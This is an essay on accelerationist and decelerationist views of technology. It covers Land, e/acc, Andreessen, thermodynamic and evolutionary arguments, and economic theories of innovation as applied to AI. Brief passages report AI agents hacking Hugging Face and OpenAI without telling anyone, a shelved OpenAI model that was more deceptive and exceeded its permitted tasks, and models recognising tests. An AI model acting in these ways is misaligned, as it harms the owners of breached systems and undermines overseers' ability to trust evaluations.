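# Accelerationist and decelerationist views of technology, and whether their theories of innovation hold for advanced AI

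## What accelerationists and decelerationists claim

Accelerationism is the view that technological progress should go faster. Decelerationism is the view that governments, companies or the public should slow some or all of that progress, redirect it, or make it wait for evidence of safety. People have argued over new machines for centuries, but these two words are recent, and most of the debate now concerns artificial intelligence (AI).

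The argument became front-page news in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other heads of AI companies then called for a slowdown. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) lists several factions rather than two camps, and the history of both positions supports that description.

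Accelerationist and decelerationist politics rest on beliefs about where new ideas come from, what separates good ideas from bad ones, who gains from innovation, and whether anyone can stop it or repair its mistakes. Economists and philosophers formed nearly all of these beliefs by watching people invent things, so theories that explain inventions like the steam engine may not apply to AI systems that do research themselves.

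### From revolutionary theory to Silicon Valley

Accelerationism began among critics of capitalism. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised poor countries to do, or go further into it. They leaned towards the second. They thought capitalism dissolves customs, borders and fixed social roles, a process they called deterritorialization, and that this process had perhaps not gone far enough. Karl Marx had similarly spoken in favour of free trade in 1848 because he expected it to hasten the revolution.

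The British philosopher Nick Land, who led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, kept the idea of acceleration but dropped the goal of revolution. Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) explains the idea through feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, correcting changes in temperature to keep a room steady. Land argues that capitalism runs on positive feedback, in which commerce and industry stimulate each other and each round strengthens the next. In this view, the loop has no purpose beyond its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". Land doesn't promise that the process will benefit people. Land also doesn't expect people to control it, because they have less time to make decisions as events speed up. Many decelerationists share this concern about time, but see it as a reason to slow AI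 down.

Benjamin Noys, a critical theorist and an opponent of accelerationism, coined the name in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) for thinkers who hoped to break through the limits of capitalism by turning it against itself. Parts of the left then adopted the label, according to *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*. The best-known result was the *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013) by Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek. They complained that capitalism now holds technology back, producing patent wars and slightly better gadgets instead of the space travel and three-hour working day people once expected. They wanted to keep the machinery of the modern economy and repurpose it under democratic planning. They wrote that Land confuses speed with acceleration, because capitalism moves fast but only along a fixed track. They also denied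 that technology could save anyone without political action.

Land answered that the line between capitalism and technological acceleration is artificial, since whatever reliably feeds acceleration simply is capital. That reply wins by definition and offers no evidence that other institutions cannot innovate quickly. Still, the left version did not last. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, finds few people who still claim it and sees the strength on the right, both among violent extremists and in a corporate revival. (Far-right "militant accelerationism", which uses violence to hasten social collapse, is a different thing and plays no part in what follows.)

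The corporate revival of accelerationism is called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the movement's announcement to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", whom *Forbes* later identified as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer. The movement's name is partly a joke at the expense of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by evidence and calculation and that had come to worry about AI. "We decided to troll them a bit," Jezos recalled in a recorded conversation, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). The doctrine itself was serious. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) derives it from thermodynamics, evolution and the merits of markets, and professes no special loyalty to biological life, because intelligence may have to leave the human body to spread to the stars. By late 2023 the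 movement was holding parties. Roose, in *The Automation Race*, describes one at a San Francisco nightclub with a banner that read "Accelerate or Die" and a crowd that wanted AI companies to release their software openly and regulators to stay away.

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

The most widely read statement of these ideas is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen (2023). It treats economic growth as the source of everything good. Andreessen argues that growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going for ever. He thinks free markets are the best way to organise a technological economy, because prices combine knowledge that no central planner could hold.

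Andreessen, borrowing from Land, calls the combination of technology and markets the techno-capital machine. New technology lowers prices, which leaves people with money to spend on other things. Their demand draws in entrepreneurs, who develop more technology. Andreessen wants to drive this spiral with intelligence, including AI, and with energy, until goods are nearly free and the Earth can support 50 billion people or more. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He reverses Land's view that the machine uses people temporarily, insisting that it "works for us".

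The definition is also hard to reconcile with the machine. If the spiral runs upward by itself, nobody needs to propel it, but if it needs a push, human choices affect its course, and a critic may fairly ask why going faster is the only legitimate choice. Andreessen answers that bad ideas have held technology back for six decades. His list includes existential risk (the danger of human extinction or permanent ruin), sustainability, tech ethics, the precautionary principle and degrowth.

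Not everyone who wants faster AI shares this philosophy. Texas Public Radio distinguishes e/acc from a "tech right" that mainly wants American dominance over China and includes the former White House adviser David Sacks. Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that accelerationists make their fortunes from the technology's success, while they accuse their opponents of acting for companies that want regulation to crush smaller rivals. Even if both charges are true, they don't show whether faster AI would be good.

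### Who the decelerationists are

Hardly anyone identifies as a "decel", a word that began as an insult in e/acc circles. In *Don't be a decel*, a 2023 essay on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith concedes that most of its targets would not describe themselves that way. He uses the word for anyone whose attitudes end up slowing technology, whether or not they intend to. His leading example is the movement against Covid vaccines, which has no theory of innovation and need not take a view on AI. The word therefore covers people who disagree about nearly everything, and at least four groups need to be distinguished.

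Degrowth economists want rich societies to produce and consume less, for ecological and social reasons. They object to the total volume of economic activity, so they might still welcome a better battery or a malaria vaccine.

Defenders of precaution care about whether a technology is shown to be safe before it is used. Under the common form of the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm. Stricter forms require innovators to show that a product is safe before they sell it. The principle applies equally to pesticides, reactors and software. Andreessen blames it for the failure to build civilian nuclear power on a large scale.

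Campaigners for an AI pause have a narrower target. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, used an open letter to call for a six-month halt in developing the most advanced systems, and thousands of people signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, in which case a six-month pause would be far too short.

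Some people favour technology in general but make an exception for the most advanced AI. Amodei is one of them, and critics call his position hypocritical because he runs a company that builds it. Another is Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, whose defensive acceleration (d/acc) would speed up protective technologies first. People in this group may agree with Andreessen about vaccines, reactors and economic growth. Their disagreement with him is almost entirely about whether AI follows the pattern of earlier inventions, so they are the hardest opponents for an accelerationist to answer with examples from history.

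Some critics care more about the direction of AI development than its speed. Chinasa Okolo's *Science* editorial "The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI" (2025) proposes AI that serves public values and is subject to democratic control. That could mean slower work on some systems and faster work on others.

### Three pictures of technology and human agency

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare Andreessen's manifesto with a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose members study the harm that AI does now to people with little power. For each text, they ask what future its authors want, whom those authors expect to win and lose, what part science plays, and how much people can change the outcome.

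Andreessen sees AI as one more step in a long history of progress, a tool that entrepreneurs can use to multiply human intelligence. MIRI expects AI to break with that history. It predicts that once AI systems surpass people, they will do the science themselves, in pursuit of goals their makers did not choose, and that people will retain influence only if governments build an international "off switch" before then. DAIR's researchers reject both views. They see technology as a product of existing power, want communities to help design it, and consider deciding not to build it a legitimate outcome.

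Andreessen, an accelerationist, and MIRI, which is pessimistic about AI, both expect AI to speed up its own development. Andreessen looks forward to this "intelligence takeoff" while MIRI fears it, and they disagree about who would be in charge afterwards.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic because each presents the future as fixed unless readers accept the remedy it proposes. The charge is only partly fair. "Disaster will follow unless governments act" is a conditional forecast, and anyone who recommends action assumes that action can work. Andreessen also ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch's line that the future is open. Land, whom the comparison leaves out, is much closer to determinism. Because the study uses only one text for each camp, it also cannot show how common these views are among the people it groups together. It does show that the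 camps differ over who has agency. Andreessen gives it to entrepreneurs, MIRI to governments acting together, and DAIR to the communities that live with the results.

### Terms

Innovation means the whole path from a new idea through development to wide use. Research and development (R&D) is the organised work at the start of that path, making discoveries and turning them into working products or methods. A laboratory can therefore make twice as many discoveries while innovation hardly changes, if factories, regulators or customers cannot keep up.

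Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, without a person directing each step. They sometimes act outside the task they were given. Texas Public Radio reports that groups of OpenAI's agents together hacked the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting anyone.

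Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build even better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the related idea of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. An explosion requires each round of improvement to come faster than the last, but recursive self-improvement can also slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

### Six questions that divide them

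The positions differ on six questions. The answers below are the usual ones, but a person can hold some without the others. Williams and Srnicek wanted faster technological progress but distrusted markets, and a supporter of free markets may still want to delay frontier AI.

1. What guides innovation? Accelerationists answer that competition does, and that markets pick out useful technologies better than any planner could. Decelerationists reply that markets select what pays, which can include products that injure people who never bought them.

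2. What limits the supply of ideas? Accelerationists point to the number of minds at work and the energy available to them, and so expect more people and more AI to bring more ideas without end. Decelerationists are split, since degrowth economists stress the limits of the planet, while many critics of frontier AI accept that it could multiply ideas and are afraid of exactly that.

3. Do ideas become benefits? Accelerationists say yes, because prices fall and innovators keep only a sliver of the value they create (about 2%, in an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that Andreessen cites). Decelerationists say that the outcome depends on who controls a technology and what they use it for, and that an estimate of how gains are shared leaves out the harm.

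4. Can anyone steer technology? Accelerationists doubt it, on the grounds that regulators know too little and that a country which holds back hands the lead to its rivals. Decelerationists think that laws and agreements can change which technologies arrive, and when.

5. Do people correct mistakes in time? Accelerationists trust trial and error, which exposes faults that no committee would have foreseen. Decelerationists answer that trial and error works only when the error is survivable and leaves time to respond.

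6. What is speed worth? For accelerationists, delay costs the lives that a new technology would have saved. For decelerationists, most benefits can arrive late and still be enjoyed, whereas a large enough catastrophe would cancel them for good.

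## Physics, evolution and markets as guides of innovation

Accelerationists hold that innovation, left alone, tends to select what is good. Economists have studied one version of this claim, about markets, for most of a century. The founders of e/acc looked for a deeper foundation in physics. In notes published in July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord described the market as the latest stage of a process that began before life.

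Some accelerationists argue that matter with a steady supply of energy rearranges itself in ways that capture more of that energy and turn it into heat. Living things do this well, and many copies do it faster than one, so life spreads. On this view, evolution is a special case of the physics, and intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation, so they consider it a kind of intelligence too. They argue that central control damages it by suppressing variety, and that people should help this process of adaptation along and follow the "will of the universe".

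Two steps in this chain rest on published science, namely Jeremy England's work on thermodynamics and Ronald Fisher's theorem about natural selection. The other steps are analogies, and they can be no stronger than the science they draw on.

### What dissipative adaptation predicts

In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks published an exact relation between heat and irreversibility. Imagine a film of a billiard ball that rolls until friction stops it. The same film run backwards breaks no law of mechanics, but it would require the atoms of the cloth to hand their heat back to the ball all at once. Crooks's relation gives the odds:

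probability of a process / probability of its exact reverse = exp(Q / kT)

Q is the heat released into the surroundings, T is their temperature, and kT is roughly the energy of one molecule's random motion. A molecular change that releases ten times kT is about 22,000 times more likely than its reverse. But the relation only compares a process with its own reverse. Jezos and bayeslord claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy, so they need a comparison between different futures.

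England, then a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to supply that comparison and called the result dissipative adaptation. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a collection of particles on which an outside force, such as oscillating light, keeps doing work. The particles start in state A and may end in state B or state C. Under some simplifying assumptions,

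ln [P(B) / P(C)] = ΔS + ΔR + ΔH − ΔF

where each Δ is the value for B minus the value for C. S is internal entropy: a state that covers more microscopic arrangements is likelier. R is the logarithm of the chance of going back to A, and it measures how easily the system moves between the two states, since a low barrier speeds traffic in both directions. H is the average heat released on the way, in units of kT. F is a correction that grows as the heat varies more from one path to another.

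The e/acc notes keep only H. Perunov and colleagues explicitly reject that shortcut, because a path that releases a lot of heat on average can still be unlikely if the amount varies too much. One of their toy models shows when heat does matter. A particle sits in the middle of three positions of equal energy, with equal barriers on either side. An outside force raises and lowers the left-hand position and its barrier together. The particle therefore hops left mostly when the barrier is low, and because the left-hand position is low then too, it releases the spare energy as heat. If the barrier is ten times kT, hops to the left become about 27 times as frequent as hops to the right. In another of their models, two routes connect the same pair of positions and the force shakes the routes out of step, so it can push the particle out by one and back by the other. The more the heat varies between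 the routes, the less often the particle makes the journey. A system can also use energy to cycle through the same states without any lasting change.

The physicist Jeremy England warned in 2015 that dissipation need not keep rising, because shaking a system can break it, as when a goblet that rings is reduced to a heap of shards. A reader quotes this warning in a comment on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

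The notes also claim that thermodynamics explains why life replicates. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, derived the minimum heat that a self-copying system must release, given its growth rate, internal entropy and durability. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived the underlying relation in another way and judged the physics serious. But the existence of this minimum does not show that releasing more heat makes a system better at replicating.

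*Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) argues that even the minimum may constrain nothing. In England's formula, the entropy produced by one act of copying must be at least the logarithm of the ratio of the growth rate to the decay rate, where decay means that the copy turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from. Real organisms hardly ever decay that way. *E. coli* bacteria die, at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation, and leave waste. With that death rate in the formula, a dividing bacterium must dissipate at least 7.6 kT, which is less than it gets from a single molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel. England estimates that it actually dissipates about 330 billion kT. Kolchinsky's criticism does not affect the argument about particles and barriers, but it removes the supposed law connecting dissipation to how fast things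 multiply.

Jezos and bayeslord then extend the theory to the universe as a whole, where it does not apply. England's derivation requires an outside force that supplies usable energy and surroundings that absorb heat. The sunlit Earth has both, but the universe has no known outside supply, so the theory gives no basis for inferring its "will". The theory is also of little use for predicting which planets will have life. As *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out, Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, receives about the same total sunlight, and turns it into heat just as thoroughly, yet it is lifeless. Whether life appears depends on chemistry, which enters the equation through S and R, and nobody can work out those terms for a planet without studying its chemistry.

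If the goal were to increase entropy, life would be a poor way to do it. Black holes hold far more entropy than all the stars, gas and planets together. The essay describes a hypothetical civilisation that uses the galaxy's whole energy output and steers two black holes apart to protect an inhabited system. This would prevent more entropy than the civilisation could produce in many times the present age of the universe.

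One commenter defends the theory on a smaller scale. Within a patch of air that sunlight would otherwise pass through, a structure that absorbs the light may well have an advantage. The author accepts that life might maximise entropy locally, under constraints, and the theory seems best limited to such cases. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) describes dissipative adaptation as "still somewhat controversial". It remains an interesting hypothesis about some systems with an outside energy supply, but it does not predict the future of civilisation.

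### From likely to good

Even if physics did favour large, clever civilisations, nobody could infer from that alone what people should want. The philosopher David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that a conclusion about what ought to be needs at least one premise about value.

An e/acc Twitter thread, reposted on a forum as *For people who don't want to go to twitter, heres the thread*, tries to close the gap between "is" and "ought" by treating "ought" as another word for "probable". Its writer admits to confusing the two on purpose, then makes a better argument. People take their values from their culture, cultures compete, and the cultures that last are those that help their followers grow in number, so values and growth should converge. This may be partly true as a prediction about which values will be common, but it gives no reason to approve of them. Many cultures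 have grown through conquest, and their growth did not make the people they conquered wrong to object.

A reader of the founding notes put the objection more bluntly by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. It is also odd to ask people to obey a tendency of nature, since nobody has to be persuaded to obey gravity. If people can choose whether to accelerate, the tendency is weak enough to resist, and they need a reason to go along with it.

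### Fisher's theorem, from genes to firms

Jezos and bayeslord base their argument for open competition on Fisher's 1930 fundamental theorem of natural selection. In their version, a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. They conclude that a society that wants to adapt should protect variety, and that regulators slow progress by reducing it.

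The theorem is true but narrower than that. Fisher proved that the part of the change in average fitness *that natural selection directly causes* equals the additive genetic variance in fitness (the part that offspring reliably inherit) divided by average fitness. A variance is never negative, so selection by itself can only improve fitness, as *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* explains. But selection also changes the conditions in which all organisms live. Fisher counted these effects separately and called them the deterioration of the environment. In a passage quoted in *Host–parasite coevolution*, he expected this deterioration to roughly cancel the gains from selection across the living world as a whole. One reason he gave is that rival organisms also evolve.

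A population's average fitness can fall even as selection favours its fitter members. Suppose one member in ten is selfish, and that selfish members have 3.3 offspring each while the others have 2.8, for an average of 2.85. In the next generation, the selfish share rises from 10% to about 11.6%. If nothing else changed, average fitness would rise by 0.008, as Fisher's formula predicts. But suppose each extra percentage point of selfishness also reduces everyone's offspring by 0.02, because there is less help to go round. The resulting loss of 0.032 outweighs the gain, and the average falls to about 2.83. Selfish members still have more offspring than the others in every generation, so their share grows until the whole population is selfish and the average is 1.5.

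*The purpose of adaptation* illustrates Fisher's theorem with a similar case. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* recounts that the geneticist Sewall Wright recognised that selection can lower average fitness whenever an individual's success depends on what others do. According to *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, most specialists now accept the theorem's mathematics but doubt that it has much biological importance, because it does not describe the total change in average fitness. This makes the theorem a weak basis for a theory of industrial policy.

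Companies often resemble the invented population. A company that skips a safety test may release its product first, and its rivals then have to skip the test too or lose customers. Each decision benefits the company that makes it, but together these decisions make the industry more dangerous than any of the companies wanted.

The step from genes to firms is also weak because Fisher's formula counts only variance that offspring inherit, and firms do not have offspring in the usual sense. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter suggested in 1982 that a firm's routines play the part of genes, since firms keep them and others copy them. But where success comes from luck, firms learn nothing by copying the winner, however much firms vary. And a firm's "fitness" is its ability to survive and grow, which it can achieve by serving customers, or by lobbying, buying up rivals or selling something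 addictive.

Still, it doesn't take a theorem to see that having many people try different things is useful, provided somebody can tell the good results from the bad. In a market, prices are supposed to show which are which.

### Dispersed knowledge

The e/acc notes argue against central control on the grounds that officials work with crude models of society. Officials see only part of it, and the information they get loses accuracy as it passes up a hierarchy. Total surveillance would not help, because society is chaotic and officials would still have to reduce it to models that a person can understand. The notes also argue that corruption at the top spoils everything below.

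Some of this is right, but chaos is a poor argument against regulation. A thermostat can keep a room warm all year even though nobody can forecast the weather a year ahead. Much regulation works the same way, by setting a limit, measuring whether it is met and correcting when it isn't. And if society is too chaotic for regulators to foresee the effects of slowing a technology, accelerationists can't foresee the effects of speeding it up either.

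The economist Friedrich Hayek made the better argument, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). The knowledge that an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and much of it concerns temporary local circumstances, such as a half-empty ship or a machine that stands idle on Thursdays. No planner could collect it before it went out of date. In Hayek's example, a tin mine fails or somebody finds a valuable new use for tin, and the price goes up. Everyone who uses tin then has a reason to use less or look for a substitute, and hardly any of them need to know more than the price.

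Hayek's argument about tin also applies to innovation. A ministry that chooses next year's inventions has to guess what people will want, while a thousand entrepreneurs can each back a different guess with their own money. The record of centrally planned economies in consumer goods supports this argument.

Hayek showed that prices are a good means of serving the wants that buyers can pay for. But prices leave out harm to people outside the sale, and they reflect a rich person's whim more than a poor person's need. Hayek knew this, and in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he accepted bans on some poisonous substances and limits on working hours, and conceded that the price system does not resolve the harm from factory smoke. Accelerationists who use his argument to oppose all rules go further than he did.

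### Creative destruction and the innovator's share

Hayek explained how markets use existing knowledge, while the economist Joseph Schumpeter was more interested in how they produce novelty. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he described "creative destruction", in which new products and methods ruin the firms that depended on the old ones. Innovators take the risk because they hope to gain a temporary monopoly, which they keep until the next innovator displaces them.

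Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned this into mathematics in *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992), work for which they later shared a Nobel prize. In their model, firms hire researchers, whose successes arrive at random but more often when there are more researchers. Each success multiplies productivity by a fixed factor and gives its owner a monopoly until the next success. What an innovation is worth to its owner is therefore

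yearly profit / (interest rate + yearly rate of replacement)

An innovation that earns $100 million a year is worth $500 million if the interest rate is 5% and the rate of replacement is 15%. If the rate of replacement rises to 45%, the value falls to $200 million. Rapid progress therefore reduces the reward for innovating, and firms that expect a lot of research in the future do less of it now.

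Aghion and Howitt concluded that a free market may do too little research or too much. It tends to do too little because innovators cannot charge for all the benefits they create, and later inventors build on their work without paying. It tends to do too much because a newcomer counts the profits it takes from the old monopolist as a gain, although for society they are only a transfer. This effect can outweigh the others when each new product is only slightly better than the last. The leading formal model of creative destruction therefore gives no general support to the view that the market's own pace is best.

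Accelerationists' favorite figure comes from William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), which estimates that innovators capture 2.2% of the total value of an innovation over its life, with future gains discounted. Nearly all the rest reaches consumers, mostly as lower prices. Nordhaus reasoned that if innovators keep part of the value of their innovations, profits should rise above the normal return on capital when productivity grows quickly, so he compared profits with productivity growth in American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators at first capture about 7% of the gain from a new technology, and judged that imitation and competition then remove about a fifth of the remaining extra profit each year.

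Andreessen calls technological innovation "inherently philanthropic" because of the estimate that innovators keep a fiftieth of the value they create. The estimate is serious evidence against the belief that inventors grow rich at everyone else's expense. But it is an average over half a century and a whole economy, and it covers only what productivity statistics record, which excludes damage to lungs or the climate. It also poses a problem for anyone who wants the state to stay out, because if innovators keep so little, the market must leave many worthwhile innovations undone, which is the usual argument for public subsidy.

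### Harm to people outside the sale

An innovation can succeed in the market and still do more harm than good, because some of its effects may be externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Leaded petrol gave drivers smoother engines and made money for oil companies, but children who lived near busy roads breathed the lead. Demand led the industry to keep selling a fuel that poisoned people for decades.

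O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make this objection to e/acc directly in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They object more to its faith in markets as the guide than to its faith in technology, and they compare its programme to managing twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system. They argue that competition, profit and speed drive AI development and conflict with safety and sustainability. They also doubt that efficiency will protect the environment, because a more efficient factory usually produces more instead of using fewer resources. They propose capping resource use and treating AI as a commons. They also suggest that an economy devoted to endless growth would in effect train AI to pursue growth as a goal. This step looks weak, though their point about incentives does not depend on it, because developers train models on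 particular tasks and ratings, and a model need not absorb the aims of the economy around it.

One reply from defenders of markets is that innovation also has good side effects, which Nordhaus's estimate suggests are enormous. That is a fair answer to someone who wants less innovation in general, but large average benefits don't make a particular product safe, as leaded petrol showed.

Another reply is to put a price on the harm. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing it. Ronald Coase argued that people can bargain to an efficient result if the law clearly defines their rights and bargaining costs little. Courts can also make companies pay for the damage they cause. These remedies keep most of what Hayek valued, since firms remain free to find the cheapest way of doing less harm. But all of them need a state to set the tax, define the rights or enforce the judgment. Liability also deters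 less when the damage could exceed everything a company owns, because the company can't pay more than that.

Accelerationists' main reply is that governments fail too. Established firms can write the rules to keep out competitors, and an official who blocks a good product rarely gets the blame for it. Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, noticed that Andreessen mentions regulation only once, in a list of enemies that includes "regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels". The danger is real, so each case involves a choice between an imperfect market and an imperfect regulator. The better choice can differ between a phone app and a pathogen, and the theories of Hayek, Schumpeter and Nordhaus don't settle it in advance.

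### When the innovator is an AI system

All these economic arguments assume that people do both the buying and the inventing, which advanced AI could change. Firms must please people because people buy their products, and markets encourage people to invent by offering rewards they want, such as money and reputation.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could reduce ordinary people's influence over markets. Most people get their purchasing power from wages, which firms pay because they need human work. If AI systems can do nearly all of that work more cheaply, wages shrink, and so does people's share of spending. Firms then find more profit in selling to other firms, governments and the owners of the machines. Prices still work as Hayek described, and resources still move promptly to the highest bidder, but that bidder is less and less often an ordinary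 person. This can happen without any AI system rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over politics and culture too, because states have listened to their citizens partly out of a need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers. These losses would reinforce each other, as people with less economic power would find it harder to get protection from the state.

People would keep their purchasing power if they owned the AI systems and lived on the profits, or if governments taxed the profits and shared them out. But today's shareholdings are very unequal, and redistribution depends on governments that still answer to people who no longer produce much. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues from mechanisms and does not measure how far they have gone, and its argument would fail if human work stayed valuable. It does establish that markets steer innovation towards what people want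 only while people have money, and that nothing within the market guarantees they will have it.

AI may also reduce the variety that Jezos and bayeslord prize. Hao, Xu and colleagues studied its effect on science in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, checked it against experts' labels, and applied it to 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years sooner. But when Hao and colleagues mapped the papers so that similar subjects lay close together, AI research covered 4.63% less of the map than research without AI. It also led to 22% less engagement among scientists with one another's work.

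So using AI helps each scientist's career but seems to narrow what science as a whole studies, much as selfishness benefited individuals in the invented population. The narrowing is small, and the study cannot prove that AI caused it, since ambitious scientists may be more likely both to use AI and to enter fashionable fields. AI methods also work best where there is plenty of data, which draws people to subjects that are already well explored. Most of the papers come from years when AI was a tool for analysis and people still chose the questions. If a few models come to choose the questions too, their shared tendencies could narrow research further. But developers could also instruct thousands of agents to pursue unfashionable ideas that would not advance a human scientist's career. The outcome depends on design and incentives, and competition between firms will not produce variety if they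 all use the same few models.

The inventor's motives also matter. Schumpeter's system makes use of the greed an entrepreneur may have, which is predictable, but an AI system may pursue something that nobody chose. OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October 2026. According to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a system does what its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

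An accelerationist can fairly point out that a private company found the fault and acted on it, presumably in part because it feared losing customers. But customers did not filter out the faulty model, and they are badly placed to notice deception, since a model that deceives well looks like one that works well. The company deliberately tested the model against a standard set in advance and decided to delay the release, which is top-down control in the language of the e/acc notes. This control also depended on the test catching the fault, which is harder to count on as models get better at recognising tests.

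Jezos and bayeslord reply that intelligence need not stay biological. If AI systems come to do the inventing, and even the wanting, they see this as evolution continuing in a better material. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. They add that people would never have existed if every earlier species had been able to prevent its successors.

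That answer relies on the value judgement that more intelligence in the universe is good in itself, whoever has it and whatever happens to the people alive now. Some people accept something close to this, and it isn't absurd, but Crooks's and England's equations don't contain it. The comparison with astronomy fails because the Earth's position is a question of fact, and caring about one's children is not a factual error. The remark about earlier species is made from the point of view of the species that survived, and *Homo erectus* might have judged the outcome differently.

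The judgement is also attractive only on the factual assumption that future intelligences will be conscious. Most people, including many in e/acc, would consider a universe full of clever machines that feel nothing a waste. The notes dismiss this worry by claiming that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage against conscious ones. They give no evidence for this, and England's theory provides none, since the heat released is the same whether or not anything feels it. England avoids the word "consciousness" because he considers it too loaded, according to Nautilus' *How do you say life in physics* (2016).

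## How economists explain the supply of new ideas

Markets can only sort ideas that people have already had. Economists use a short formula to explain how fast people have new ones. If one constant in the formula is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep living standards growing forever, much as Andreessen hopes. If that constant is above zero, growth fades unless research effort keeps increasing. Because birth rates are falling in most of the world, the second case implies stagnation.

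### Why an idea is unlike a machine

The economist Paul Romer built the modern theory in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), work that later earned him a Nobel prize. The theory starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Charles Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, compares a computer with a spreadsheet program. A firm that wants to equip a million workers needs a million computers, but the program only has to be written once. Economists call the computer a rival good and the program a nonrival one.

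A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk explains why this matters with the example of a factory that makes 100 cars a day. If the owner builds an exact copy, with the same number of workers and machines, output should rise to 200. The second factory uses the same designs, so nobody has to reinvent the car or the assembly line. If the owner also improves the designs, the two factories make more than 200. Doubling the workers, the machines and the ideas therefore more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale. Machines alone can't keep growth going, because each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before.

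So income per person depends on the number of machines per person but on the total stock of ideas. A bigger population has to divide its machines among more people, but everyone can use all the ideas, and there are more people to think of new ones.

### The idea production function

An idea production function is a formula that gives the growth of technology from research effort and from what people already know. A common version is

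growth rate of technology = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, for example the number of transistors on a chip. For a whole economy, economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, which is the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. R is research effort, usually the number of researchers. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.

λ (lambda) shows how much extra researchers add when they all work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers bring twice the growth. If λ is 0.5, they bring only 41% more, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work.

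β (beta) shows how quickly improvements get harder to find as technology advances. Suppose λ is 1 and a technology has become twice as good. If β is also 1, improving it by a further 1% takes twice as much research as it used to. If β is 3, it takes eight times as much.

In Romer's model β is 0, so A drops out of the formula. Old ideas help researchers find new ones just enough that a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate for ever. If λ is 1, permanently doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate.

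Charles Jones objected in 1995 that this had not happened. The number of American researchers had multiplied, and growth had stayed about the same. Jones's own model sets β above 0. Growth then stays steady only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which means

steady growth rate of technology = (λ/β) × growth rate of research effort

If λ = 1, β = 3 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 4/3, or about 1.3%, a year. Because of that progress, each further percentage point of growth takes about 4% more researchers every year, which matches the growth in their number.

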